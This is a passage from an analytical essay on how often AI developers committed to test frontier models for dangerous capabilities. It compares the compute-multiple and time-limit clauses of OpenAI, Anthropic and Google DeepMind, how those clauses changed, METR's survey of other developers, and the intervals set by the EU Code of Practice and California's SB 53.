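OpenAI had by far the smallest multiple, but under steady growth it would not have tested most often. At 12-fold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes just over 22 months. In that time, OpenAI's twofold clause would have required six tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy, with its three-month limit, would have required seven, and Google would have aimed for the same number. After Anthropic extended its limit to six months, its count fell to three.

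Growth is not steady, however, and the multiples matter most during a large training run. A run that reaches ten times the effective compute of the last tested model in 100 days, at an even pace, passes twice that model's compute on day 20, four times on day 40 and six times on day 60, all before a three-month limit. OpenAI's clause was the strictest for dangers that appear during such a run. Anthropic's clause was the strictest for dangers that come from fine-tuning and tools between runs, because OpenAI had no time limit and Google's was only an aim.

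The fourfold limit that Anthropic dropped would hardly have mattered at the ordinary 9-fold rate, because six months of growth at that rate is a factor of three. At the 81-fold rate, six months of growth is a factor of nine, and the limit would have required a new assessment before the end of the fourth month. Whether to reassess that early now depends on Anthropic's judgement.

### What the multiples leave out

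A small multiple is safer than a large one only if everything else is equal, and the three companies differed in at least four other ways.

The clauses differ in their buffer, the gap between the level that triggers a company's alarm and the danger level. In the worst case, the buffer left room for 1.5-fold growth at Anthropic in 2023 and none at Google DeepMind in 2024. OpenAI set no figure, so nobody can calculate its margin. A company that tests at every doubling but sets its alarm just below the danger level has less room than one that tests at every sixfold increase and sets its alarm at a tenth of the danger level.

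The companies also had different definitions of effective compute, or none in OpenAI's case, and Anthropic changed its own in 2024. These differences can reverse the order in which tests fall due. Take an invented model that used three times the computation of its predecessor. Better methods multiply the value of that computation by 1.3 if the company estimates it from loss, and by 2.2 if it estimates it from coding skill. Effective compute has then grown either

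$$3 \times 1.3 = 3.9 \quad \text{or} \quad 3 \times 2.2 = 6.6$$

A company would have to test this model under a sixfold clause based on coding skill, but not under a fourfold clause based on loss.

Counting tests also gives a quick automated run the same weight as a month of expert work. Anthropic could meet its 2023 clause with a multiple-choice test if the model scored low enough, but its 2024 clause called for a comprehensive assessment. A company could easily learn more from three of the 2024 assessments than from six of the lightest tests the 2023 clause allowed.

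Finally, the tests covered different dangers. OpenAI listed nuclear and chemical weapons among the risks it would test for at each doubling. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no critical level for either. Google already tested for those risks but called them only candidates for inclusion, so the sixfold interval did not formally apply to them. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no schedule for judging cyberattack capabilities, which OpenAI and Google both covered.

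### The reasons the companies gave

The companies explained some of their changes and passed over others:

| Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, three months to six (2024) | Frequent tests took time from thorough ones |
| Anthropic, sixfold buffer removed (2024) | The science of evaluations could not support a specific figure |
| Google, sixfold and three-month clauses removed (2025) | None |
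| OpenAI, twofold clause removed (2025) | None for the removal itself, though it explained why it wanted more automated tests |
| Anthropic, fourfold clause removed (2026) | None for the clause, only general reasons for the rewrite |

None of the three companies explained the removal of its compute clause, and none adopted another measure of growth in its place.

OpenAI was more open about another way it might loosen its commitments. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised that if it relaxed its requirements because a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The same update removed the twofold clause without comment. OpenAI could easily have made a similar promise about testing schedules.

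### METR's survey and the other developers

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as updated in November 2024, says that evaluations "are to be conducted" before deployment, during training and after deployment. The December 2025 edition says they "typically" take place at those three points. METR doesn't explain the added word, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision, between the two versions, to make tests during training conditional on its forecasts.

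In the later edition, METR found that nine of twelve companies addressed the frequency of evaluations in their policies, all except Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. METR describes this element as concrete timelines for "when and how often evaluations must be performed", but only three of the clauses it quotes, those of Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft, give a multiple of growth or a number of months.

Naver's clause looks like a copy of Google's, since no other company in the survey combines a quarterly goal with a sixfold trigger. The quarterly goal makes the trigger nearly redundant under steady growth, because performance would have to rise more than sixfold every three months, or 1,296-fold a year, to reach it before the next evaluation. The trigger would matter mainly when Naver replaced a small model with a much larger one soon after an evaluation.

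Microsoft's clause resembles Anthropic's from 2024. Microsoft runs a quick "leading indicator assessment" during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. It repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and tools. Models that show frontier capabilities then go through a deeper assessment. Microsoft does not use a multiple of compute to trigger reassessment.

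Microsoft promised to run its quick check "at least every six months", the kind of plain maximum that Stein-Perlman had wanted from Anthropic. Anthropic's policy gave less certainty about timing, but its six-month limit triggered the slower, more thorough assessment, whatever the quick check had found.

The other developers with timing rules used events or test scores:

- Meta runs an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint and goes further only if the model performs well enough.
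- Amazon evaluates "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before it deploys a new frontier model.
- Magic tests any model that exceeds the current frontier in coding before releasing it publicly. A staff member also reports the models' benchmark scores to the board every quarter, which is an interval for reporting and not for dangerous-capability tests.
- G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, starts with benchmarks. If its model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely under a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under it too.

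G42's rule saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but it depends on how well and how recently somebody else tested the comparison model. If elicitation has improved since that test, both models may be more dangerous than its result suggests.

None of the companies in the survey copied OpenAI's twofold clause or Anthropic's fourfold one. Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026, which leaves Naver as the only one of the twelve companies known to have a growth multiple, unless Naver has also revised its framework.

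### Intervals in the EU Code and California's SB 53

Two outside sets of rules now affect when the three companies have to assess their models or report on them. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it in 2025. The other is California's Senate Bill 53, which is binding on large developers. METR quotes the relevant passages of both:

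| Source | When | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | At "appropriate trigger points" | Light evaluations, such as automated tests |
| EU Code | Before placing a model on the market | A full risk assessment |
| EU Code | When it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds | A full risk assessment and an updated Model Report |
| EU Code | At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | A full risk assessment and an updated Model Report |
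| SB 53 | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Published summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
| SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |

The six-month rule in the EU Code covers both reporting and testing. Measure 7.6 requires the company to send the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report, its account of a model's risks. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever this duty applies, so the company generally has to assess the model again as well as updating the report.

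OpenAI and Google, whose own frameworks set no interval, have therefore accepted one through the Code. That interval applies only to models already on the market, so it doesn't replace the tests during training that their original clauses required.

The Code lets companies define trigger points for the light evaluations by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. A twofold or fourfold clause would fit this well, but the Code doesn't require one or suggest a number. The companies may have set numbers in separate compliance documents, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep some of their legal commitments outside their main frameworks.

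Google seems to have borrowed from the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the company reassesses improved models because the justification for accepting their risks may have been "materially undermined". Measure 7.6 of the Code, which came out about two months earlier, has the same phrase in nearly the same sentence. Google did not adopt the Code's six-month limit.

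SB 53 sets intervals for reporting, not for testing. Every three months, developers must summarise "any assessment" of the risk from using their models internally, which release-based rules largely miss. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they inform California's Office of Emergency Services in writing. Because the rule covers only "any assessment", it doesn't by itself oblige developers to carry one out. The law comes closer to doing so where it requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, but it lets them decide when to do those assessments.
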